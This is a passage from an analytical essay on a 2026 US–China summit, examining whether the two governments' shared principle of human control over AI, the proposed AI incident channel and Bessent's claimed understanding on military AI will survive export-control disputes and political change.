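The talks took place during a sharp dispute over technology. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. According to the Bloomberg report in Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was promoting the dialogue at the same time.

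China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing had several available, including letting the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later that month. The trade truce ran only until 10 January. In his CNBC interview, Bessent also said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. New START had expired in February, and the Pentagon still expected China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

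None of this stopped the two presidents from meeting or talking about human control. Bessent said this was because the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". On this view, the two governments have separated a few shared dangers from their rivalry, much as the American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. China's conduct gives this view some support. In 2022 China cut off military talks over a visit to Taiwan, and at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024 its delegation protested against American restrictions. In 2026 it faced a new restriction in the week of the summit but still publicly called for cooperation on AI safety.

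China had other reasons to be patient, however. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If Beijing wanted to keep Trump friendly until it had settled the chip dispute, it would have avoided a quarrel over AI safety whatever it thought of the subject. The AI talks may have survived because they were attached to a trade negotiation that both sides wanted to continue. If so, a breakdown in that negotiation could end the AI talks too.

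The other explanation is that the principle lasts because neither government has to do anything to keep it. The events of November do little to decide between this and Bessent's explanation, because both predict that the principle would survive. Suppose someone begins by thinking the two equally likely, and that the principle had a 95% chance of surviving the chip rule on Bessent's explanation and a 90% chance on the other. Its survival would then raise the probability of Bessent's explanation only from 50% to 51%. Surviving a demand for real sacrifice would be stronger evidence. If the chance of that were 80% on Bessent's explanation and 20% on the other, survival would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

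No such test had occurred by the end of the summit. The closest substitute is to compare the parts of the agreement that require work with those that do not. Both governments repeated that humans should stay in control, which took no further work. The incident channel would have required them to decide what to report and who would report it, and after eight weeks they had not done so. Eight weeks is a short time in diplomacy, and the 1963 hotline took months to negotiate after the Cuban missile crisis. Still, this pattern fits the second reading better than the first.

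Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding is a complication, because a serious promise about conventional war would require both militaries to give something up. Each wants AI to help it act faster than the other, and in September the United States announced a command for autonomous warfare. The same month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". Governments with these plans would normally bargain hard over a limit on autonomous operations and insist on a written text, but as far as is known, these two did neither. The most likely explanation is that they did not expect the understanding to limit them much, and its terms are undefined, so it does not have to.

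Officials could still use the dialogue to develop concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agreed with the principle but told VOA that experts still lack such scenarios. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The proposals from Brookings and Fudan would give officials a place to start. If they began to define "major" actions, each military would learn what it might have to give up to keep the promise, and outsiders would learn whether the governments still wanted it.

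The understanding also depends heavily on two people. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and his party had just lost control of Congress. Senator Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw September's working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the leaders' friendship. The launch notices between Washington and Moscow don't depend on such a friendship, since duty officers send them whoever is president. An AI incident channel could work the same way once there are written rules for when to use it.

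Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They had also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US–China relations, The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The plan would be a natural place to write down what Bessent described. If the plan's Chinese text included the words "military decisions", there would be much less reason to doubt his account.
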